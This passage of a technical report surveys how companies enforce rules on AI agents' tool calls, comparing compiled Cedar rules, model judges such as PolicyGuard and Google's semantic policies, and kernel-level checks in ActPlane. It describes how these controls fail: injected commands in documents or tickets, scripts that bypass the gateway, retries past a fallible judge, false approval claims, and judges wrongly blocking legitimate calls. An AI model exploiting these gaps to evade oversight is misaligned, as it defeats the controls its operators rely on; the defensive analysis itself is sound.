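A trial run applies a new rule to current calls without enforcing it, whereas a replay uses old calls. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes trial runs in AgentCore, where the engine evaluates trial rules alongside the active ones on every request. Only the active rules affect the decision. The engine logs how often each trial rule matched and how often it would have changed the decision.

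According to AWS, if a trial rule never changes a decision over a sustained period, enforcing it won't block current traffic. But a ban that can never match won't change any decisions either. If the company tries a ban on sending reports outside the company and sees no matches for a month, perhaps nobody sent one or the rule reads the wrong argument. Someone should send a forbidden report to a harmless test address and confirm that the rule matches.

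AgentCore evaluates each trial rule together with the active rules but separately from other trial rules. Suppose the company tries out a permit for `create_report` and a ban on outside destinations at the same time, and no active rule permits reports. The engine already refuses every report, so the ban never changes a decision. The company therefore can't tell from the trial how many reports the ban would stop once the permit is active.

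AgentCore has two settings named LOG_ONLY, so the company also has to choose the right one. The first applies to a single rule. The second applies to the whole policy engine, and turning it on stops the gateway from enforcing any rule, including those marked as active.

A trial also works for rules that depend on an agent's earlier calls, such as a read limit. But in a trial the agent can continue past 50 customers, whereas under enforcement it might have stopped or asked for help. The number of customers above 50 in the log is therefore a poor estimate of how many calls the limit would refuse.

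### Changing rules that are already in force

When someone adds or changes a history rule, AWS ends open sessions and read limits start again from zero, so an agent can read more than it otherwise could. The record of earlier approvals is also lost, so if a rule requires a supervisor's approval, the agent has to get it again.

Moving a read limit from a trial to enforcement also updates the rule, so it probably ends sessions too. The company can avoid granting a second allowance by making the change after an hour without reads, when the count would be zero anyway.

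When the written policy changes, a model that translates the whole document again may alter rules that nobody meant to change. AutoCedar limits this risk by recording which conditions came from which sentence. Suppose the musician decides that only the producer of this album should be able to download it. AutoCedar sends only the changed sentence back for translation and review, and the conditions for band members and the embargo keep their approval. It then checks the new policy against the whole revised target.

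### Reviewing the support agent's rules

A reviewer who reads a translated rule first may start to interpret the written policy to match it. It is better to write down some requests and the right answer to each before looking at the rule. Vatsa and colleagues prepared the expected decisions for their tests this way, without consulting either system's output. The list should include both requests that the rules must allow and requests they must refuse.

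For the three example rules, the list could begin like this, assuming that the company wants to limit how many different customers Dana can read through the agent:

| Test | Right answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read 50 different customers, then another | Refuse the last | The rule counts repeated reads of one customer |
| After that refusal, return to an earlier customer | Allow | Refused calls use up the allowance |
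| Request 60 different customers at once | Allow only 50 | The rule counts completed calls |
| Reach the limit, open a new session and read a new customer | Refuse | The count belongs to the session |
| Search for "Smith" | Return only customers with open tickets, and count each one | The rules cover only `get_customer` |
| Read a customer with no open ticket, with `open_ticket` set to true by the model | Refuse | The interceptor doesn't overwrite the model's value |
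| Read a customer while the ticket system is down | Refuse | A missing fact switches off the ban |
| Email a customer about her own refund | Allow | The ban covers all email, or no rule permits it |
| Email her another customer's record | Refuse | The rule checks only the address |
| Send a report to the internal dashboard | Allow | The ban has an exception, but no rule permits reports |

The reviewer may have to ask the policy's author some questions, such as whether a colleague's ticket counts or whether an outside vendor may receive reports.

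Some tests can fail even if the translation is faithful, and rewording the rule won't help. The company would have to track where data came from to block the email with another customer's record, and keep its count outside the session to pass the test with a new session.

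## Having a model judge each call against the written policy

A company can leave its policy in prose, without translating it, and have a language model read it each time the agent proposes a call. The model judge returns a verdict of allow or deny, usually with a reason. Google offers one on its cloud platform called semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026.

### Google's semantic governance policies

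An administrator writes a rule in plain English and applies it to one tool or to everything an agent does. According to Google Cloud, the software evaluates the rule as written and doesn't translate it into a policy language. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, Google's gateway intercepts the model's response before the agent receives it. The judge then gets five inputs:

- the user's current request
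- the rules that apply
- the list of available tools, with any rules attached to them
- the conversation so far
- the proposed calls

It checks whether each call fits what the user asked for and, separately, whether the call complies with the company's rules. A call must pass both checks. The first needs no written rules and is on by default, though a company can switch it off.

If the judge denies a call, the engine replaces the model's response with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call. The message gives either the judge's reason or text the company wrote for that rule.

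Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The agent has a single rule, according to Pogorelec's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026): until the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at the company's domain, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority".

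| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the company's controller | Allow | Passes both checks |
| Email to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Deny | Breaks the company's rule |
| Delete the drafts in a folder, because hidden text in a document said to | Deny | The user didn't ask for it |

The rule doesn't mention deletion, and the agent has permission to delete drafts, so only the comparison with the user's request stops the third call. If a command planted in a support ticket led the support agent to try to email records to a stranger, the same check could stop that call. If Dana asked for that email herself, the call would match her request, and only the company's export rule could stop it.

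The judge examines what the model proposes, so it doesn't see calls that the agent's ordinary code makes by itself. AgentCore's policy engine checks those calls too, because it examines each request on its way to the tool.

### The argument for a judge

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some rules depend on meaning, such as whether an email discloses something about a customer.
2. The fields of a call can't always capture that meaning.
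3. Something therefore has to interpret the call while the agent is running.

Only one of the support company's three rules fits it.

| Rule | Depends on meaning once the company has defined its terms? | Can fields decide it? | Needs interpretation at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 customers an hour | No | Yes: customer ids and times | No |
| Only customers with an open ticket | No | Yes: the ticket's status | No |
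| Never export customer data | Yes | Only the destination | Yes, for the content |

The first two rules are ambiguous as written, but the company can define "read" and "open" once, before the agent runs. Defining "export" doesn't settle whether a message like "someone on your street is short of money" discloses customer data. FORGE's labels make that judgment unnecessary by blocking harmless messages too.

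The conclusion therefore holds only if the company wants to let the harmless messages through. Even then, a person could interpret the messages instead of a model. A model would also not need to read the whole policy at every call, because only the content of outgoing messages needs interpretation.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) make a broader case for judges in *PolicyGuard*. They found 43 requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A check that sees only the call's arguments could verify 14 of them. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on the result of an earlier tool call. By their own labels, however, 10 of those 29 need only an earlier result, such as a booking's fare class, which ordinary code can read. The remaining 19, or 44% of the requirements, depend on what the customer or the agent said.

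They also prove that a check can't make up for missing history. Let A be the proposed call, H everything before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy. The lowest average squared error of a check that sees only A is:

```
E[ p(1 − p) ]  +  E[ Var(p | A) ]
```

The first term is the error that remains even when the check has the full history. The second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose an agent makes the same booking call twice, once after the customer confirmed it and once without asking. A check with the history can judge both calls correctly, so the first term is zero. Without the history, the best a check can do is give each call a probability of one half of complying with the policy, which makes the second term 0.25.

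The proof shows that a check needs the history, but not that it needs a language model. NOMOS's compiled rules also record whether the customer has confirmed a change. A model is useful because customers can say "yes" in many different ways.

### How PolicyGuard works

PolicyGuard places a judge between the agent and its tools. For each call that would change data, the judge receives the conversation, the full policy and a checklist for that tool, which a language model wrote beforehand from the policy. The judge marks each item as met or not met and passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences on what is missing, for example that the agent hasn't offered insurance.

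As designed, PolicyGuard does not send calls that only read data to the judge. It would therefore never check `get_customer` or `find_customers`, and two of the support company's rules would go unenforced. A language model also classifies which tools change data, and it might well misclassify `create_report`.

Kang and colleagues measured how many of 50 airline tasks an agent got right in all four attempts. The judge was always the same model as the agent. ToolGuard, an earlier system, compiles the policy into Python checks.

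| Model | No check | ToolGuard | Judge with the policy alone | Judge with policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

The separate judge seems to matter. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist, it reached only 50%.

The version given only the policy is closest to Google's design, and it did much worse. It lowered success from 59.6% to 54.4% on τ²-bench's shop tasks and from 19.3% to 14.9% on the telecom tasks. The version with the checklist raised success by about one point on each. Google's judge may do better, since it reads short rules instead of a policy several pages long.

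But turning a policy into a checklist can introduce mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared their checklist with the airline policy by hand and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, 8 partly and 1 not at all. It also gave some passengers three free bags where the policy gives four. The judge's instructions make the original policy authoritative and the checklist only a guide, but the judge still may not follow the policy when the two disagree.

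### Where judges go wrong

The tasks fall into two groups, those where the agent should refuse the customer and those where it should make a change. With the checklist, the judges blocked these shares of the attempted changes:

| Judge | Blocked when the agent should refuse | Blocked when the agent should make a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 14 of 14 | 95 of 233 (41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 4 | 93 of 255 (36%) |
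| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 of 19 | 164 of 296 (55%) |

The right-hand column isn't an error rate, because an agent that should eventually change a booking may try to do so before the customer has agreed, and the judge is right to block that call. The number of these tasks completed in all four attempts didn't fall for any model, so the agents usually recovered after a block.

Some blocks were plainly wrong. One customer replied, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and Gemini rejected this because it wasn't the literal word "yes". The agent succeeded at that task in one of four attempts with the judge and in all four without it. In another task, the judge required the agent to formally offer insurance that the customer had already declined.

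The judges wrongly passed two calls, both times because they relied on the agent's claims. Sonnet accepted that a gift card with $200 on it would cover a $192 charge, and Gemini accepted that a certain flight existed. Neither call did any harm, but only because the airline's own software then rejected it.

A judge has only the facts in its input. Google recommends putting facts that a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, in the agent's instructions. For the rule about open tickets, the judge would need customer 4812's ticket status, which the call `get_customer(4812)` doesn't contain. If Dana had mentioned an open ticket, the judge might treat her claim as true. In an example from Google Cloud's advice on writing rules, a marketing campaign requires a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the approval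 now appears in the conversation.

PolicyGuard's judge is instructed to trust only what a tool result confirms, which helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their requests, the number of tasks handled correctly in all four attempts fell from 24 of 24 to 21, compared with 18 without a judge. More persistent customers are harder to resist. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers who invent a story and adapt it after each refusal, and two run-time defences reduced failures by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average. Those failures include cases where the agent resisted the customer but didn't complete the legitimate part of the request.

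The same call can also get different verdicts at different times. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec, warns that verdicts "may vary" and recommends a trial run before enforcement. A trial is worth doing, but a correct verdict during the trial doesn't guarantee the same verdict later. If a judge wrongly allowed a forbidden call 2% of the time, and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting the call through at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Repeated verdicts on the same call are probably not fully independent, but the company should still limit how often an agent may retry after a denial.

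Kang and colleagues reply that compiled rules have this uncertainty too, since a model may misread the policy while translating it. They are right, but a misreading in a compiled rule affects every matching call in the same way, so one good test can expose it and one correction removes it. A judge can later misread a sentence that it read correctly in every test. Kang and colleagues write that PolicyGuard "raises but does not guarantee" compliance.

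A policy written for a model judge also needs much of the precision that compiled rules need. Google advises using exact limits and the names of the tools' arguments, because models handle "$50" better than "reasonable". One of its examples of a bad rule forbids refunds to "angry shoppers" outside business hours but doesn't specify a time zone.

### Gaps, delay and cost

Google's judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which reach the agent piece by piece as the model writes them. Developers often use streaming to make chat feel faster. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed call produces either an error or no verdict, so a developer who turns on streaming could disable enforcement without noticing. The setup instructions do configure the gateway to block requests if the judge fails.

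Each verdict also takes time. In PolicyGuard's tests, the median delay for a call that passed was 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average GPT 5.4 task time rose from 32.4 to 45.3 seconds. A smaller judge, GPT 5.4-mini, cut the median delay to 2.6 seconds and removed nearly all of the added task time, but the success rate fell from 58% to 52%.

Yu and colleagues built their own version of a PolicyGuard-style judge and compared it with NOMOS on the airline tasks. Runs with the judge took 74% longer on average, 37.1 seconds compared with 21.3. The judge made 347 model calls in 250 runs, while NOMOS made none and took about three microseconds per decision. The two did about equally well at the tasks, whereas in Kang and colleagues' results the judge clearly beat ToolGuard's compiled checks. The quality of the compiled rules therefore probably matters more than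 the choice between compiled rules and a judge. When Yu and colleagues switched to a judge that ran on their own hardware, the agent completed 16% of tasks five times in a row, compared with 32% with NOMOS. That gap matters for a company that can't send customer conversations to an outside model.

Cost is a smaller concern. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard added $2.25 to the cost of 200 runs, or about a cent each. But Google's judge also examines reads. In a sample log entry, one verdict on a refund used 1,859 text tokens, nearly all of them input. At that rate, 50 customer lookups made one at a time would use about 93,000 tokens, and more as the conversation grew.

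### Why a judge suits the export ban better than the read limit

To enforce "50 customers an hour", a judge would have to find every customer id in the conversation, discard repeats and reads more than an hour old, and count the rest. A short program does this exactly, but a model may miscount, and its input may be incomplete. PolicyGuard shortens messages of more than 1,500 characters before the judge reads them, which could remove ids from a long search result. Dana's other conversations may not be in the input at all, and if two calls are judged at the same moment, each could be counted as the fiftieth.

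A reliable count needs a store that every call updates, and a model judge doesn't provide one. Google's table of controls assigns rate limits to its API gateway products, and user intent and business rules to the judge. One of Google's sample rules for the judge still depends on a running total. It allows at most $50 in account credit "per interaction", so if an agent issued two credits of $30, the judge would have to add them correctly to catch the violation.

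The export ban is a better match because the judge has the message and the conversation in front of it. Suppose the agent has read the records of customers 4812 and 5077 and proposes one of these emails to customer 4812:

| Email to customer 4812 | Scan for fixed patterns | FORGE's label for each customer | A judge that reads correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We open at nine on Saturday." | Allow | Block | Allow |
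| "Your refund will arrive on Friday." | Allow | Block | Allow |
| "Your neighbour's card was declined." | Allow | Block | Block |

Only the judge can give the right answer in all three rows, though it won't always do so. It loses that advantage with `create_report`, which sends records that never appear in the conversation. For those calls the judge has only a filter and a destination to check, and a list of approved destinations works better.

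### Formal rules that call a model

A company can combine different methods in the same policy. According to AWS, a single AgentCore rule can include conditions on a call's arguments, on earlier calls and on a score from a model-based check. The bank's ban on Social Security numbers works this way. So does the rule in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, which runs a filter for violent content on the `prompt` field and blocks the call if the score exceeds 0.2. The model supplies only the score, while the rule sets which calls to check, which field to read and what score is too high.

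The support company's question is more specific: does this email reveal anything about a customer other than its recipient? An interceptor could put that question to a model, along with the email and the recipient's record, and add the answer to the request as `reveals_other_customer`. The export rule for email would then be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
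)
unless {
  context.input has ticket_email &&
  context.input.to == context.input.ticket_email &&
  context.input has reveals_other_customer &&
  context.input.reveals_other_customer == false
};
```

As with `ticket_email`, the interceptor must overwrite any answer that the agent's model wrote. Since this is an ordinary Cedar rule, a solver can prove that no email goes to any address except the one on the ticket, whatever the model answers. The model's mistakes then have limited effects:

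| What the model does | Result |
|---|---|
| Misses a disclosure | Customer 4812 may receive another customer's data, but nobody else does |
| Reports a disclosure that isn't there | The rule blocks a legitimate email |
| Gives no answer | The rule blocks the email |

The proof assumes that the address on the ticket is correct and that every email passes through the gateway. It doesn't cover the first row of the table, where the company depends on the model and has to measure how often it makes mistakes.

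The design works because the model's answer, like the history in a read limit, can only take permissions away.

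## Rules that a check on API calls cannot enforce

Some sentences in a company's policy can't become rules on tool calls, however good the translation is. AWS's translator lists these sentences separately, and AWS gives four common reasons why they can't be translated. The company can then rewrite them, move them to a different control or leave them to people.

### AWS's four reasons

| Why the rule goes on the list | AWS's example | What would help |
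|---|---|---|
| It isn't about an action | "Agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest" | Training, instructions and evaluation |
| It requires a change instead of a verdict | Redact a Social Security number before storing a note | A program that edits the note |
| The language can't express it | No wire transfers on weekends or US federal bank holidays | A better language for weekends, and data for holidays |
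| It needs facts outside the engine's reach | At most ten transfers a day for each customer, across all sessions | A counter that all sessions share |

Neither a better policy language nor more data would fix the first rule, because it doesn't name any action the agent may or may not take. If a bank's agent advises a customer in chat to leave $40,000 in an account that pays no interest, there may be no tool call to block. The bank could write narrower rules about particular calls, such as a ban on withdrawals that trigger a penalty, but each would prevent only the harm it names. A model judge could apply the rule to tool calls, but it would sometimes be wrong.

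In the second case, a policy engine can refuse to store the note but can't edit it. An interceptor at the gateway could remove the number and send the rest. Rules that require an action raise a related problem. Under "Answer every complaint within a day", for example, the engine could raise an alarm when the day is over, or refuse the agent's other calls until the agent replies, but it couldn't write the reply.

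The weekend rule fails only because Dogwood, which can compare points in time, has no function for the day of the week. Rego has one, and an example from Styra, a company that makes tools for Rego policies, uses it to test for Saturday and Sunday. A holiday rule needs data in any policy language because many holidays change date from year to year. Cloud Custodian's *Example offhours policy*, which concerns switching servers on and off, uses a list of full dates for this reason. The bank would also have to choose a time zone. An example rule from Open Policy Agent converts each request's time to the user's local time and looks up the business hours for that zone in a data file. A bank that uses Dogwood could have an interceptor do these checks and add the result to the request in a field such as `bank_closed`.

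Enforcing the fourth rule requires a counter kept outside the sessions rather than a better policy language. Other rules depend on facts that no system records, such as whether a customer understood a warning, and can't be enforced until someone starts recording those facts.

### Salesforce's rules for agents

A single clause can mix parts that software can check with parts that it can't. Salesforce (2026) publishes mandatory rules for other companies' agents that use its APIs. Its servers can check every call they receive, but they have no access to the agent's own machine or the developer's records. On that basis, the main clauses divide as follows:

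| Clause | Enforceable on calls? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use valid credentials | Yes | The servers check the credentials on each call |
| Stay within the rate limits | Yes | The servers count the calls from each registered app |
| Don't get around the rate limits | Partly | A developer could spread calls over several apps that seem unrelated |
| Don't share or sell credentials | Partly | A buyer's calls carry valid credentials, though they may come from an unusual address |
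| Don't disguise the calling app | Partly | The credentials identify the registered app, but the registration may be misleading |
| Don't hide an agent behind a chain of other agents | No | The servers receive only the last agent's call |
| Access only the data the agent needs | Partly | The servers can restrict records and fields once someone has listed what the agent needs |
| Keep only the data the agent needs | No | The developer stores the data on other machines |
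| Use the APIs made for agents | Partly | The servers can't always distinguish an agent from other software |
| Don't test for vulnerabilities without permission | Partly | Some probes are easy to recognize, but others look like ordinary errors |

Salesforce's servers can fully enforce a clause when they hold the relevant facts, such as which credentials are valid and how many calls have arrived. The two data clauses come from one sentence on data minimization, which limits both access and retention. Salesforce could make the access limit stricter by having developers declare the fields their agent needs when they register it. For the retention limit, it has to rely on its API terms, the contract that contains these rules.

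### How much of a policy ordinary code can enforce

Hong and colleagues tried to estimate how many requirements ordinary code can enforce without a language model, which they call symbolic enforcement. They began with 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 49 gave the agent no policy, 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", and seven stated rules precise enough to check.

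They chose two of the seven, an airline's customer-service policy and a policy for in-car voice assistants, and added the 88-rule medical policy, which language models had written for the study. They set aside sentences that only gave information, concerned something outside the agent's behaviour or didn't fit the available tools. For the rest, they asked whether any of six kinds of check would work:

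- validating a call against its arguments and stored data
- restricting the format of the agent's output
- controlling the order of calls
- tracking where data goes
- getting the user's confirmation through a fixed dialog
- replying with a fixed template

| Policy | Sentences | In scope | Enforceable | Share of those in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
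| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the 93 requirements are easy to enforce, and only five need data tracking or rules about the order of calls. But a gateway can't enforce all 93 (74% of the 126), because some depend on fixed dialogs and reply templates, which control what the user sees, not what the agent sends to an API. Validating calls is enough by itself for about 61 requirements, or 48%, so a gateway can probably enforce between 48% and 74%, provided it can look up the stored data.

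Hong and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound, since other kinds of check may exist. But their choice of policies tends to raise the estimate, because they could study only policies that already stated precise rules, and most benchmarks had none. They also excluded "No PII should be stored persistently" (PII is personally identifiable information) because an agent's behaviour can't satisfy it, though a hospital would still have to enforce that rule somewhere.

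Code couldn't enforce four kinds of requirements. Some concerned tone, and some told the agent not to make things up. Others set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's. The rest took common sense to apply, such as a ban on offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A company could replace that ban with a cruder rule that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But the agent then couldn't compensate a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

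Even when a rule is enforceable, someone has to know enough to write the check. Of the 34 enforceable medical rules, Hong and colleagues coded 23 by hand, and the benchmark's software already enforced one. Coding the other ten required medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

The checks were still useful. With the policy only in its instructions, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of the airline runs and 23% of the medical runs. The checks made those violations impossible, and the share of tasks completed rose from 68% to 70% for the airline agent and from 59% to 67% for the medical agent. The airline increase is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current agents may break fewer rules.

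### Actions that never reach the gateway

The support agent's four tools all go through the gateway. Suppose the company adds a fifth, `run_script(code)`, so that the agent can tidy up spreadsheets. The gateway would check the call that starts the script, but the script's own actions may never pass through it:

- **Local files:** the script could read a customer list that a colleague had saved on the same machine, without any `get_customer` call.
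- **Other scripts:** it could run a program that the agent wrote earlier, so the text of the call looks harmless.
- **Other credentials:** it could use a database password from a settings file, or the permissions of the machine it runs on.

The third path can give broad access to data. An agent on AgentCore has its own cloud identity, and according to AWS, that identity's permissions apply to everything the agent does. The platform's settings can't narrow them for a single run, although the agent's code can obtain temporary credentials with fewer permissions. If the identity can read the customer table, the script can read it too, and the read limit doesn't apply.

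The company's simplest defence is to leave the tool out. If the agent needs to run scripts, the company can restrict what those scripts do. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a program that runs scripts in a small language with no built-in access to the machine. A script can reach files or other programs only through operations that the program provides, and the program checks each operation against a Cedar policy. This approach suits short maintenance jobs better than coding agents, which need to run many existing programs.

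### ActPlane and rules in the operating system

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so a check there also covers scripts.

They collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents, and sorted them by what a check would need:

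| What the check needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring a variable |
| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

ActPlane covers the last two groups, which contain 607 policies. Few policies of this kind can be enforced exactly as written. Only 26% of those about files or system events spelled out every command and path. For the test-suite rule, someone has to find out which command runs the tests in that project. ActPlane therefore lets an agent write rules for itself, but the agent can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

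In the style of the paper's examples, a rule for the support company might be:

```
source CUSTOMERS = file "/exports/customers.csv"

rule no-upload:
  block connect "*" if CUSTOMERS
  because "Customer data must stay on this machine."
```

ActPlane enforces such a rule by labelling files and running programs:

1. A script opens the customer file and gets the label `CUSTOMERS`.
2. The script copies the data into an archive, which gets the same label.
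3. A second program opens the archive and gets the label too.
4. The second program tries to connect to an outside server. The kernel refuses, and the agent receives the reason from the last line of the rule.

A gateway might receive only the call that started the script. But a program that has read the file can't make even a harmless connection. Labels cause the same problem in FORGE.

GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies into rules that compiled, at about three cents each. To test whether such rules work, Zheng and colleagues took 38 of the policies and had a language model write five work sessions for each. The agent followed the policy in two sessions and broke it in the other three, once each through a direct tool call, a script and an action hidden in a harmless-looking file. In a session with a violation, a defence succeeded if the agent went on to comply. In a session without one,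 it succeeded if it didn't wrongly interfere.

| Defence | Violations corrected (of 114) | Obedient sessions handled correctly (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

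The defences did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane led mainly because it did better on scripts and hidden actions, and the three defences that check tool calls caught almost none of the hidden actions. Scripts and hidden actions made up two-thirds of the violations in the test, so the overall scores would be closer for an agent that can't run scripts.

ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations whether or not it explained its refusals, but the agent complied after 98% of detections when it received a reason and after 31% when it received only a generic refusal. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions in which the agent followed the rules, nearly always because a rule was too broad. That is almost a quarter of those sessions, a high rate of false alarms for everyday work.

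In a separate test of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane, using rules that a model wrote from each task's description, stopped 78 of these (74%). The 28 it missed involved harmful chat messages, unsafe file contents and changes inside a separate service, such as an edit to a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. It slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by at most 8.4%.

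The missed database changes suggest that checks in the kernel can't replace checks on API calls. ActPlane can detect that a program connected to the customer database, but not which customer it requested. It couldn't enforce "50 customers an hour" or the open-ticket rule, so a company whose agent runs scripts would need both kinds of check.

### When permitted answers reveal a forbidden fact

A company can check every call and still disclose something it meant to protect. Suppose the support company adds a tool that returns the average spending of any group of two or more customers, because nobody may learn what one customer spent. The agent asks about three pairs:

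| Pair | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | $50 | $100 |
| Ben and Cho | $70 | $140 |
| Ann and Cho | $60 | $120 |

Adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second gives twice Ann's spending (100 + 120 − 140 = 80), so Ann spent $40, Ben $60 and Cho $80. Each answer obeyed the rule, so a check applied to one call at a time would allow all three.

The company could record every answer and refuse any question that would complete such a calculation. After answering the first two questions, the tool would refuse the third. But the company's record doesn't include what people already know. If Dana handled Ben's ticket and knows that he spent $60, the first average alone reveals Ann's spending.

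A query budget, which caps the number of answers, is easier to enforce. It limits the total information that gets out. Ten yes-or-no answers, for instance, can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities (2¹⁰). But it can't guarantee that a particular fact stays secret. Two averages can be enough to reveal one person's spending, and ten yes-or-no answers can identify any whole-dollar amount below $1,024.

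The budget also can't reset every hour, as a read limit can, because someone could combine averages obtained before and after a reset. People who share what they learn need a joint budget, or each could ask for part of the calculation.

A budget can promise more if the tool adds random noise to its answers. In differential privacy, the standard mathematical treatment of this idea, a number ε measures how much an answer can depend on one person. Including or leaving out that person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. For k answers the bound is:

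```
e^(kε)
```

With ε = 0.1 and a budget of ten answers, the factor is at most e, or about 2.7, whatever the recipient already knows. The answers can still reveal a limited amount about a person. The noise also makes averages of small groups almost useless, and the tool has to stop answering when the budget runs out. Noise can't protect ordinary lookups either, since Dana needs the exact date of a refund.

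Refusals can reveal facts as well. Under the open-ticket rule, a refused call for customer 4812 shows that she has no open ticket. If the agent gets a different error for an id that doesn't exist, it can also work out who is a customer. The company can prevent the second disclosure by returning the same message in both cases.
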